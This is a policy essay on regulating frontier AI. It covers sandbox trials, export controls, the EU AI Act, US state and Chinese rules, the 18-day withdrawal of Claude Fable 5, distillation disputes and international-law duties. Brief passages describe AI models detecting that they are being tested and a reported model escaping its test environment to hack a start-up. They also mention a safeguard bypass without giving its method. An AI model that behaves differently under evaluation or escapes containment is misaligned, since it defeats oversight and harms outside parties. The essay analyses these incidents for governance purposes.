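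The most demanding tool is a duty to show that a product is safe before selling it, which puts strong precaution into law. This gives companies a reason to produce evidence, but the effect depends on the standard of proof. Some AI models in 2025 might have helped novices make biological weapons. A law that required proof of safety would have kept those models off the market, perhaps for years. One that required only reasonable safeguards might have changed nothing, because the companies added safeguards anyway. Extensive proof is also expensive, so a strict duty could leave the market to the richest companies.

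*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a compromise based on an economic model. The regulator first decides whether a system may go straight to the public or must enter a sandbox, a limited trial that reveals more about its dangers. After the trial, the regulator either allows the release or has the system withdrawn. The usual remedy for a harmful product, a tax equal to the harm it does to others, does not achieve the best outcome in the model because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers really expect.

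This achieves the best outcome in the economists' model, but real trials are less informative, because an AI model may detect that it is being tested and a small trial misses the interactions that come with wide use. A staged release, in which each larger group of users requires new approval, would catch more of these effects, provided that the regulator can still withdraw the AI model at every stage. The developer therefore could not publish the model's weights. A staged release also would not stop a company from releasing a similar model from another country.

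## How far can one country's law contain the risk?

A foreign AI company can mostly ignore a country's law unless it needs something there, such as customers, chips or data centres. The United States, China and the European Union therefore have far more power over AI than other governments, but a dangerous model can still fall outside the law of any one of them.

### How a state reaches AI made abroad

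Territory is the firmest basis for legal power. Inside its borders, a country can inspect an office, seize a server or arrest a director, whoever owns the company. International law gives countries more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there, so even an ambitious law can usually be enforced only against people or assets at home. Several frontier AI developers have their headquarters in California, which gives California more direct power over AI than most countries have.

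A country can also use access to its market to regulate companies based elsewhere. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, and in some cases to a system outside the EU whose output people use inside it. A company that refuses to comply risks losing access to a market of about 450 million people.

Under the effects doctrine, a state can claim authority over conduct abroad that causes harm in its own territory. An American court used it in 1945 to apply competition law to a foreign aluminium cartel that had restricted imports into the United States. The doctrine suits AI in one respect, since a cyberattack using an AI system may do damage thousands of miles from the system's developer. But states usually apply it after the harm has occurred, and a court will struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the country, which is also a problem in liability cases.

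A state can also control what developers need. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, including many chips made elsewhere with American technology. The American think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-aimed controls delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek still developed competitive models. Developers also increasingly make progress through better algorithms rather than more chips. The two views are compatible because a control can delay a model without preventing it. An article in Just Security similarly concludes that export controls may delay competitors but can no longer determine who leads in AI. A year's delay could still be useful if hospitals and power companies used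 it to improve their defences.

### Where that reach ends

Published weights are the clearest limit on what one country's law can contain, because nobody can recall them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A government can forbid companies to host a published model, but it can hardly find every private copy. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models under export control in January 2025 but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the whole rule that May. The Constitution also limits American law. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path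 to regulating open-weight models.

Remote access causes a different problem because export law traditionally assumes that a controlled item moves from one country to another. When somebody in Brazil uses a model on an American server, the weights stay in the United States and only "access to capability" crosses the border, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* puts it. The American government can order the company to cut off the user, while the Brazilian government can try to block the service but can't inspect the model.

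Companies may also move. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad restrictions may encourage "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which developers choose the country whose rules suit them, and may leave regulators knowing less about where models go. A frontier developer can't easily move thousands of staff and several data centres, but it could more easily rent computing power abroad for one training run or release a model there first.

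Many laws also take effect only when a company offers a model to others. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Such laws don't cover models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable ones. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped its test environment and hacked a technology start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Two members of Congress then introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". Because a model can harm outsiders before its release, laws that apply only from release may take effect too late.

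Finally, governments compete for investment. According to Chatham House, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models because they feared for their own companies. China has binding rules on AI, though they mostly address risks other than catastrophic ones. American opponents of regulation often say that the United States should not adopt rules because China will not, an argument that an article in Lawfare calls a fallacy.

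### One country's share of the risk

If ten countries each had an independent 1% chance per year of releasing a catastrophic AI system, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If one country passed a law that eliminated its own risk, the combined risk would fall only to 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%.

If only two countries develop such systems and each carries a 5% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost the same as before. But a perfect law in one country would nearly halve the total, to 5%. If half of that country's AI activity then moved to the other and was just as dangerous there, the other's risk would rise from 5% to 7.5%.

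| | No law | Perfect law in one country | Perfect law, but half the activity moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries with 1% each | 9.6% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Two countries with 5% each | 9.75% | 5% | 7.5% |

Five of ten countries would need perfect laws to achieve what one country's perfect law achieves when there are only two. With two countries, a perfect law in one would cut the chance of a catastrophe over ten years from 64% to 40%, or to 54% if half the activity there moved to the other country. With ten countries, a perfect law in one would cut the chance only from 63% to 60%, even if no activity moved.

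Real laws are imperfect, but the same reasoning gives a rough rule. For small risks, the fraction of world risk that a national law removes is about

s × e × (1 − m)

where s is the country's share of the risk, e is how effective the law is against activity that stays, and m is the fraction of activity that moves. If risk followed computing power, with 75% in the United States and 15% in China, a law that was 80% effective and drove away 10% of activity would remove 54% of world risk in the United States, 11% in China and less than 1% in a country with a hundredth of the computing power.

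Risk may not be proportional to computing power, since a careless company with few chips could be more dangerous than a careful one with many. One country's law could also change the risk from another. If Chinese developers learn from American models, American restraint could reduce the risk from China too. But a strict American law could also lead investors to put more money into Chinese companies. Still, the calculation implies that how much a country's law can reduce the risk depends on where developers are, and that most countries could write an excellent law and remain almost as exposed as before.

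### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed rules for frontier models but few frontier developers, so it relies on foreign developers wanting access to its market. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and give information to the businesses that build on them. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the company can contest this.

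A company with such a model must evaluate it, including by having testers attack it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the power to fine began in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, so there has been little time to test it.

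The Act defines a systemic risk as one that can spread at scale, is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. Kolt and colleagues criticise its neglect of cascades. The requirement that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities causes another difficulty. If hundreds of hospitals depended on one mediocre model, they could all fail together without any advanced capability being involved.

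The definition is also regional, because companies have to assess systemic risks "at Union level". The Act therefore protects people in Africa or Asia only if the danger also affects Europe. Most catastrophic risks would affect Europe, but a model that helped criminals disable one African country's banks might not.

In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed another part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems such as AI used in recruitment. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps, and the Commission says the ban began to apply in December 2026. The EU can therefore still add rules quickly when a harm is obvious and few companies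 defend it.

Enforcement also needs expertise and computing power. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated about €1 billion to enforcing and implementing the Act, while industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. To check a company's tests, a regulator needs engineers who could otherwise work for the company and enough computing power to repeat at least some of the tests, though it doesn't need to match that spending.

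### California, New York and Illinois

American states have better access to the developers but less certain authority. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which partly closes the gap for unreleased models.

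From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, so publicity may deter it more than the fine.

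Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits would address the main weakness of the Californian approach, which relies heavily on what companies write about themselves. But until 2028, a state that suspects a published framework is misleading will have to find evidence some other way.

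The federal government may override all three. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to discourage state rules and asked his advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would displace them, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois still passed its law the following year. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker rules, it would remove much of the binding law on frontier models in the country with most of the developers.

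### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have bound companies since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad, which the authorities can order blocked. Providers are responsible for the content their systems produce, and a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and an official filing. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

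The Measures do not cover organisations that develop a model but do not offer it to the Chinese public. A company could therefore keep a model for internal use, or offer it only abroad, without triggering these duties. Most of the rules concern illegal or politically unwelcome content rather than biological weapons or loss of control. A voluntary government framework does cover such dangers.

Kolt and colleagues expected a comprehensive AI law, first circulated as a draft in March 2024, to replace the Measures. China has meanwhile extended its existing law, and amendments to its Cybersecurity Law that mention AI took effect in January 2026. The government also has informal influence over companies that isn't written in the statutes. It could probably stop a Chinese release as quickly as any government could, but foreigners have little way of knowing whether or why it would.

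### The 18 days without Fable 5

The United States showed in June 2026 how far one government can reach. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which was only for selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

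On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and said the known bypass revealed only minor flaws.

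The government's supporters described a much more serious danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the withdrawal lasted 18 days. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in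 *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible and said this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question counts as releasing the technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release. It could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but the same rules exempt ordinary software from this kind of control even though experts can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

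A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover such access. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none was required to. The procedure was therefore fast but had few of the checks that might catch a mistake.

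The case is strong evidence that one government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide. The government needed no treaty or foreign court because the company was within its territory. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, yet British users lost access too. Washington could protect other countries by switching off a dangerous model, but they have reason to be uneasy about this protection because it could also switch off a safe model that their hospitals relied on.

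It also shows how little a government achieves by withdrawing one model if others can do the same thing. Anthropic tested several older or less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that all of them could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, criminals could have got the same help from a Chinese model throughout the 18 days.

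American control over new models has since become less visible. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In August it reportedly completed a framework for frontier models but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, American law could leave foreign safety testers with less information than before.

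### The distillation accusation

The US government could not simply order Chinese companies to stop copying American models through distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use by competitors, but breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime.

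In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is one a busy programmer might reach, so a company checking accounts one at a time could easily miss the pattern. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In April, the White House accused Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports.

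Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, made the accusation more specific on 8 September by naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) gives their estimate of the scale as billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware. CyberScoop quotes them calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

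China rejected the accusation the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). There is independent evidence for the practice, though not for every allegation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several reasons for the country's progress, so calling it "the core" may be an exaggeration.

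Distillation weakens two kinds of national control. It makes export controls on chips less effective, because a Chinese company with fewer chips can save some of the computing power it would have needed to develop an ability from scratch. It also lets some of an American model's abilities leave the country through its answers, even though the American company keeps the weights secret. The model's safeguards may not be copied along with its abilities. For example, the classifiers that screen requests to Fable are separate systems, so a company that trained on Fable's answers would not automatically acquire them.

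American companies can close suspicious accounts, limit each customer's queries and share warnings. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models may not keep their abilities as detection improves. A foreign company that had to find new ways to hide its use of each generation of American models might fall behind. But it would still have the model it had already trained, because no American court can make it delete that model.

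Washington's other options would also hurt Americans. Officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, which opposes a ban but supports safety duties for open models. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". According to an article in Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations wrote to oppose broad restrictions. Many American businesses already have copies of these models. Sanctions could discourage those businesses from using them and reduce the Chinese companies' income, but would not recall the weights or bind users in other countries. The United States would need China's cooperation to change what Chinese developers do at home.

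### Do national rules spread abroad?

Supporters of national regulation can reply that a good law usually has effects beyond the country that passed it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules become global standards. Companies may apply a strict European rule everywhere because making separate versions of a product would cost more, and foreign governments may then copy the rule. For instance, after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered its main rights to customers worldwide.

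AI rules have some influence outside the places that wrote them. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Chatham House. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in placing extra duties on high-impact uses and on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The similar laws in California and New York suggest that American states also influence one another. The safety frameworks that California requires are public, so a regulator in Kenya can read them even without authority over the companies.

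The evidence against a strong Brussels effect is at least as good. Chatham House concludes that it "has yet to materialize in AI", because many governments that might have copied the EU have turned to softer rules or to closer relations with the United States or China. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024, citing uncertainty about European regulation, and refused to sign the code of practice in 2025. The EU has since delayed part of its law, which gives others less reason to copy it. The effect of EU law is also hard to separate from the companies' own plans, since several had published safety frameworks before the Act required anything of them.

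How far a rule spreads probably depends on whether a company can comply with it in one market alone. Developers train a frontier model once and then offer it in many countries, so if the EU requires a test for dangerous capabilities, users everywhere can benefit from the result. Safeguards can vary more easily by market, since a company could run a strict classifier on requests from Europe and a looser one elsewhere. The Fable case was an extreme example of a rule that a company could not apply selectively, because an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. Most laws apply by location, which companies can check much more easily than nationality.

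The effect also fails where a developer does not want to sell in the European market. A military laboratory sells nothing in Europe, and a company that publishes its model weights anonymously has no European revenue to lose. These developers might still copy a useful safety technique, but the EU could not compel them to.

Even a partial Brussels effect could matter more than relocation. In the two-country example, half of the regulated country's activity moved abroad, leaving a risk of 7.5%. If the law also led companies in the other country to adopt safeguards that halved their risk, the total would fall to 3.75%, which is lower than the 5% that would remain under a perfect law with no relocation or copying abroad.

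## What does existing international law already require of states?

A government that leaves its AI companies unregulated could be breaking international law, even if it breaks none of its own laws. The first binding treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention, does not specifically address the risk of human extinction, so any duty to reduce that risk would have to come from older and more general rules. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that these rules already oblige states to regulate AI.

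"AI and the Failure of Global Governance" treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. It also argues that the right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, even uncertain ones. Because many experts consider AI such a threat, it concludes that states must regulate AI whether or not they have signed a treaty about it. Each step is open to challenge, and an older rule, the duty to prevent cross-border harm, may be a firmer basis for an obligation to regulate.

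### Where international law comes from

International law comes from treaties, custom and general principles rather than from a world parliament. Treaties bind the states that join them. Custom consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them, and it binds almost all states. A state can escape a customary rule only by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. General principles, such as good faith, are ideas common to most legal systems, and courts use them to fill gaps.

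A judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, binds only the states in the case, but lawyers treat its reasoning as some of the best evidence of what customary international law requires. Customary law matters for AI because the United States and China can decline to join a treaty but cannot easily opt out of an existing customary rule.

### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

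In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and trees in the United States. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible, although a private company owned the smelter. They ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause such damage in another, if the case is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

In 1949, the ICJ stated a broader rule that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Two British warships had struck mines off the coast of Albania. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the court concluded that it must have known about them and should have warned the ships. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws two conditions from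 the judgment. The state has to know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it.

In July 2025 the court applied the duty to prevent harm to climate change in an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question from a UN body. It was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history, according to the American Society of International Law. Some governments had argued that the duty covers only direct harm, like the smelter's fumes, and not a global process to which every state contributes. The court rejected this argument and held that states must prevent significant harm even when it results from many contributions that are each insignificant. If the same reasoning applied to AI, the duty would cover harm that accumulates as well as a single disaster.

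The duty is one of due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to stop activities under a state's control from harming other states. A state does not breach it merely because harm occurs, only if it failed to do what it reasonably could. The court described what this involves for the climate, and most of the elements have a plausible equivalent for AI:

| Element | What the court requires for the climate | Possible equivalent for AI |
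|---|---|---|
| Rules and enforcement | Laws for public and private operators, with effective monitoring | Binding duties for developers and an agency that can check them |
| Information | States actively seek scientific evidence about the risk | Government testing of frontier models |
| Standards | States take account of current international standards, including non-binding ones | Comparing national rules with technical standards |
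| Assessment | States assess particularly significant projects in advance | An assessment before a very large training run or a release |
| Notification | States warn and consult others where this is necessary to prevent harm | Telling other governments about a dangerous capability |
| Capacity | States with greater means do more | Stricter duties for the United States and China than for states with few experts |

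### How foreseeable must the harm be?

The court considers both the probability and the severity of harm, and the state has to do more as either rises. The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law, took the same approach in its 2001 articles on hazardous activities. The articles' definition of risk expressly includes a low probability of disastrous harm. A claimant would therefore not have to prove that an AI catastrophe was likely.

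Uncertainty still affects how much a state has to do. The court called the standard for climate change "stringent" partly because the risk is scientifically undisputed. Bengio and colleagues found that experts are divided about loss of control over AI. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, since criminals already use AI in them. The duty may therefore be strictest for the risks with the strongest evidence, even if other risks could cause more harm.

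A state might prefer not to test frontier models, because what it learned could later count against it. The requirement to seek information is meant to prevent that, but it applies only to states with the means to investigate. The United States would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about a danger from a model hosted on its territory, or that it couldn't act on it. When it learned of a possible danger in Fable 5 in June 2026, it got the model withdrawn within hours. It couldn't do the same for a model whose weights are public, so it would have to take reasonable steps before publication.

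### Does the duty apply outside the environment?

The basic rule extends beyond the environment, since the mines off Albania were not an environmental problem. But the climate opinion concerns the environment, and a government could argue that its detailed requirements apply only there. The disagreement is about how many of those requirements apply to other kinds of harm.

Penelope Ridings, who leads the ILC's work on due diligence, raises this point in a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast. The court may have allowed for a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or it may have treated due diligence only as a standard for judging how well a state performs some other duty. On the narrower view, a claimant would first have to find a separate rule that covers AI.

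States have disagreed for years about the same question in cyberspace. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Some governments consider this duty binding, while others do not. The experts added in 2021 that the norm applies only if a state is aware of the operation or has been notified of it in good faith, and that states need not monitor all activity on their networks. According to UNIDIR, the duty's legal status, the conduct expected, the knowledge required and the threshold of harm are all unsettled. If governments cannot agree on this duty for cyberattacks, which they have discussed for much longer, a court could not simply assume that they have agreed on it for AI.

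The International Law Commission (ILC) may eventually clarify the law on due diligence. It added the topic to its active programme in 2025 (ILC, *Due diligence in international law*, 2025), and Ridings completed her first report in 2026. She proposes to identify elements of due diligence common to all fields, possibly including digital technology. Another member, Oyarzábal, calls the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026), so clarification is unlikely to come soon.

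The ILC's 2001 articles cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. An engineered pathogen that kills people abroad would fit the existing law fairly well, and a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid might too, but a slow loss of trust in public information would not. The duty also depends on territory. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to link some harmful AI systems to any particular jurisdiction. This is a serious problem for copies of a published model, but much less of one for the large companies that train frontier models, whose offices and data centres are easy to find.

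### Is precaution binding?

Precaution can be a sensible way to make decisions without being law. Druzin and colleagues also claim that it is a general principle of international law, and their best evidence from outside environmental law concerns health. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology refer to precaution. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let members adopt provisional food-safety measures when the science is insufficient, and EU courts apply the principle to medicines and consumer products. But EU courts apply EU law, and the WTO rule permits precautions without requiring them. These examples do not show that states generally accept a duty to take precautions against every dangerous technology.

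Druzin and colleagues cite several authorities against their own position. In a 1998 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body said the precautionary principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had recognised it as a general or customary rule. Even for the seabed, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only "a trend" towards making it customary law in 2011.

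In its climate opinion, the ICJ treated precaution as a guide for interpreting other rules and as part of due diligence, but did not call it a separate customary duty. It agreed with the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A government therefore cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction wherever the duty to prevent environmental harm applies. For AI, precaution can strengthen an existing duty but probably cannot create one.

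Druzin and colleagues also think it logical to make developers prove that their products are safe, since developers have most of the information. They concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way in Argentina's case against Uruguay over pulp mills on their border river.

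Precaution is more useful to a government that wants to regulate. If a country banned a foreign AI model and faced a trade complaint, it could cite the WTO's 2001 asbestos ruling, which allows governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The country would still have to follow the trade rules. The EU lost the WTO case over its ban on hormone-treated beef because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment.

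### The right to life

The right to life appears in all the main human rights treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the argument that the right binds China depends on the right's status as customary international law.

Human rights law mainly binds states. Under UN principles, companies should respect human rights, but these principles are not legally binding. States must not kill people arbitrarily, and they must also protect people from others, so a state can violate the right to life by failing to regulate a private company. The ICJ reasoned similarly about greenhouse gases. A claimant does not have to attribute the company's conduct to the state, because the state's wrong is its own failure to regulate.

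It is harder to show that an uncertain threat is enough to create a duty to act. In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. A possible AI catastrophe some years from now would not meet that test.

Druzin and colleagues rely on broader interpretations of the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, says the right covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European court has applied the duty to protect life to dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs, requiring states to regulate their "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". A similar requirement for frontier AI would come close to a licensing law.

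These authorities support the argument less than they first seem to. In the European court's main case on waste sites, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), an expert report had warned officials about methane at a rubbish tip nearly two years before an explosion killed 39 people. The danger was local and well understood. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the UN committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. It found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their home and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time for protective measures to work. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to protect people from AI.

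Druzin and colleagues also argue that no benefit of AI could justify extinction, so developing it in a way that led to extinction would be disproportionate. Few people would dispute this, but the argument assumes that extinction would result, which is in doubt. The cases better support a duty to investigate a serious risk and set up a working system of supervision. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later research.

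Courts disagree about whether a state owes this duty to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant damage to people outside it. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it dismissed a complaint by young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over their emissions. The ICJ did not settle the question in its climate opinion. The American government therefore has a clearer duty to protect Americans from an American model than to protect Kenyans, though Kenyans might still benefit if its developer made the model itself safer.

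### Courts, proof and discretion

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, for example in a treaty or a general declaration. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and China has no such declaration in force. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that it might be hard to find a court to test the precautionary principle against AI. They turn to human rights law partly because many bodies can already hear complaints of human rights violations.

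Human rights claims against states work best in the places with the fewest frontier AI developers. People in France or Britain can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights. No regional human rights court has authority to decide such a case against the United States or China, and neither country allows individuals to complain to the UN committee. A European judgment could improve European law, but it would not bind either country.

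If a court did have jurisdiction, the claimant might not have to prove damage to establish a breach, because the ICJ held that a state can breach its duty without causing any. The claimant has to prove causation only to obtain reparation, such as compensation, and must then show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the injury. Scientists can estimate how much each state has contributed to greenhouse gas emissions, but nobody keeps similar accounts for AI.

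If a company in one country distils a model made in another, and criminals in a third use the copy to attack hospitals in a fourth, each government could blame the others. Investigators might also be unable to tell whether the attack would have succeeded without AI. The court accepts that several states can share responsibility for the same damage, but the injured state would still have to show what each government had failed to do and how that failure contributed. A state that brought a claim before any disaster would avoid this problem, because it would ask only for better regulation.

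A state that has suffered no injury may not be able to bring such a claim. But the court allowed any state to complain about a breach of the duty to protect the climate, because all states share an interest in commons such as the atmosphere. It is unclear whether safety from dangerous AI is a shared interest in the same legal sense. The International Law Commission (2026) decided in July to study obligations owed to all states, which lawyers call *erga omnes* ("towards all").

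The discretion that due diligence leaves to governments gives them the most room to avoid responsibility. A complete absence of rules would be hard to defend, but both leading AI powers have some measures in place. The United States could cite state laws, federal testing and the order against Fable 5. China could cite its security assessments and its voluntary framework. A judge who thought these measures weak might still hesitate to call them unreasonable, especially when experts disagree about what would work. The ICJ insists that courts can assess a state's diligence objectively, so this discretion has limits, but nobody knows what they are for AI.

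Claims about procedure would be easier to prove, since a government either assessed the risk to other countries or did not, but they could still be disputed. In the cryptography case of 2026, states that had to rely on public statements could argue that they deserved the same warning as Britain. The American government could reply that AI had discovered the weaknesses, not created them. It could also cite the ILC's 2001 articles, which let a state withhold information vital to its national security.

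### What an advisory opinion could achieve

An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent, because a majority of the UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ any legal question. The climate case shows how a few small states can get the Assembly to do this. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) reports that the idea began with students whose communities were already losing crops and drinking water to climate change. The students first persuaded their own governments, and a coalition of small island states led by Vanuatu then took the proposal to the Assembly. UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* reports that the Assembly adopted the request by consensus.

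A request about AI could ask the court what states must do to prevent developers on their territory from seriously harming other countries. A clear answer could settle whether the duty to prevent harm extends beyond the environment, and which of the court's climate requirements apply to AI. National courts could use the opinion when interpreting their own law, and small states could cite it in negotiations to argue that powerful governments already have a duty to act.

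The court could not order those governments to sign a treaty. In the climate opinion it held that states must make good-faith efforts towards collective action but are free not to conclude treaties. It also cannot invent rules that states have not yet accepted. If it found too little agreement among states about AI, its answer could weaken the case for a duty. When the Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the judges said in 1996 that they could not decide whether using them would be lawful if a state's survival was at stake.

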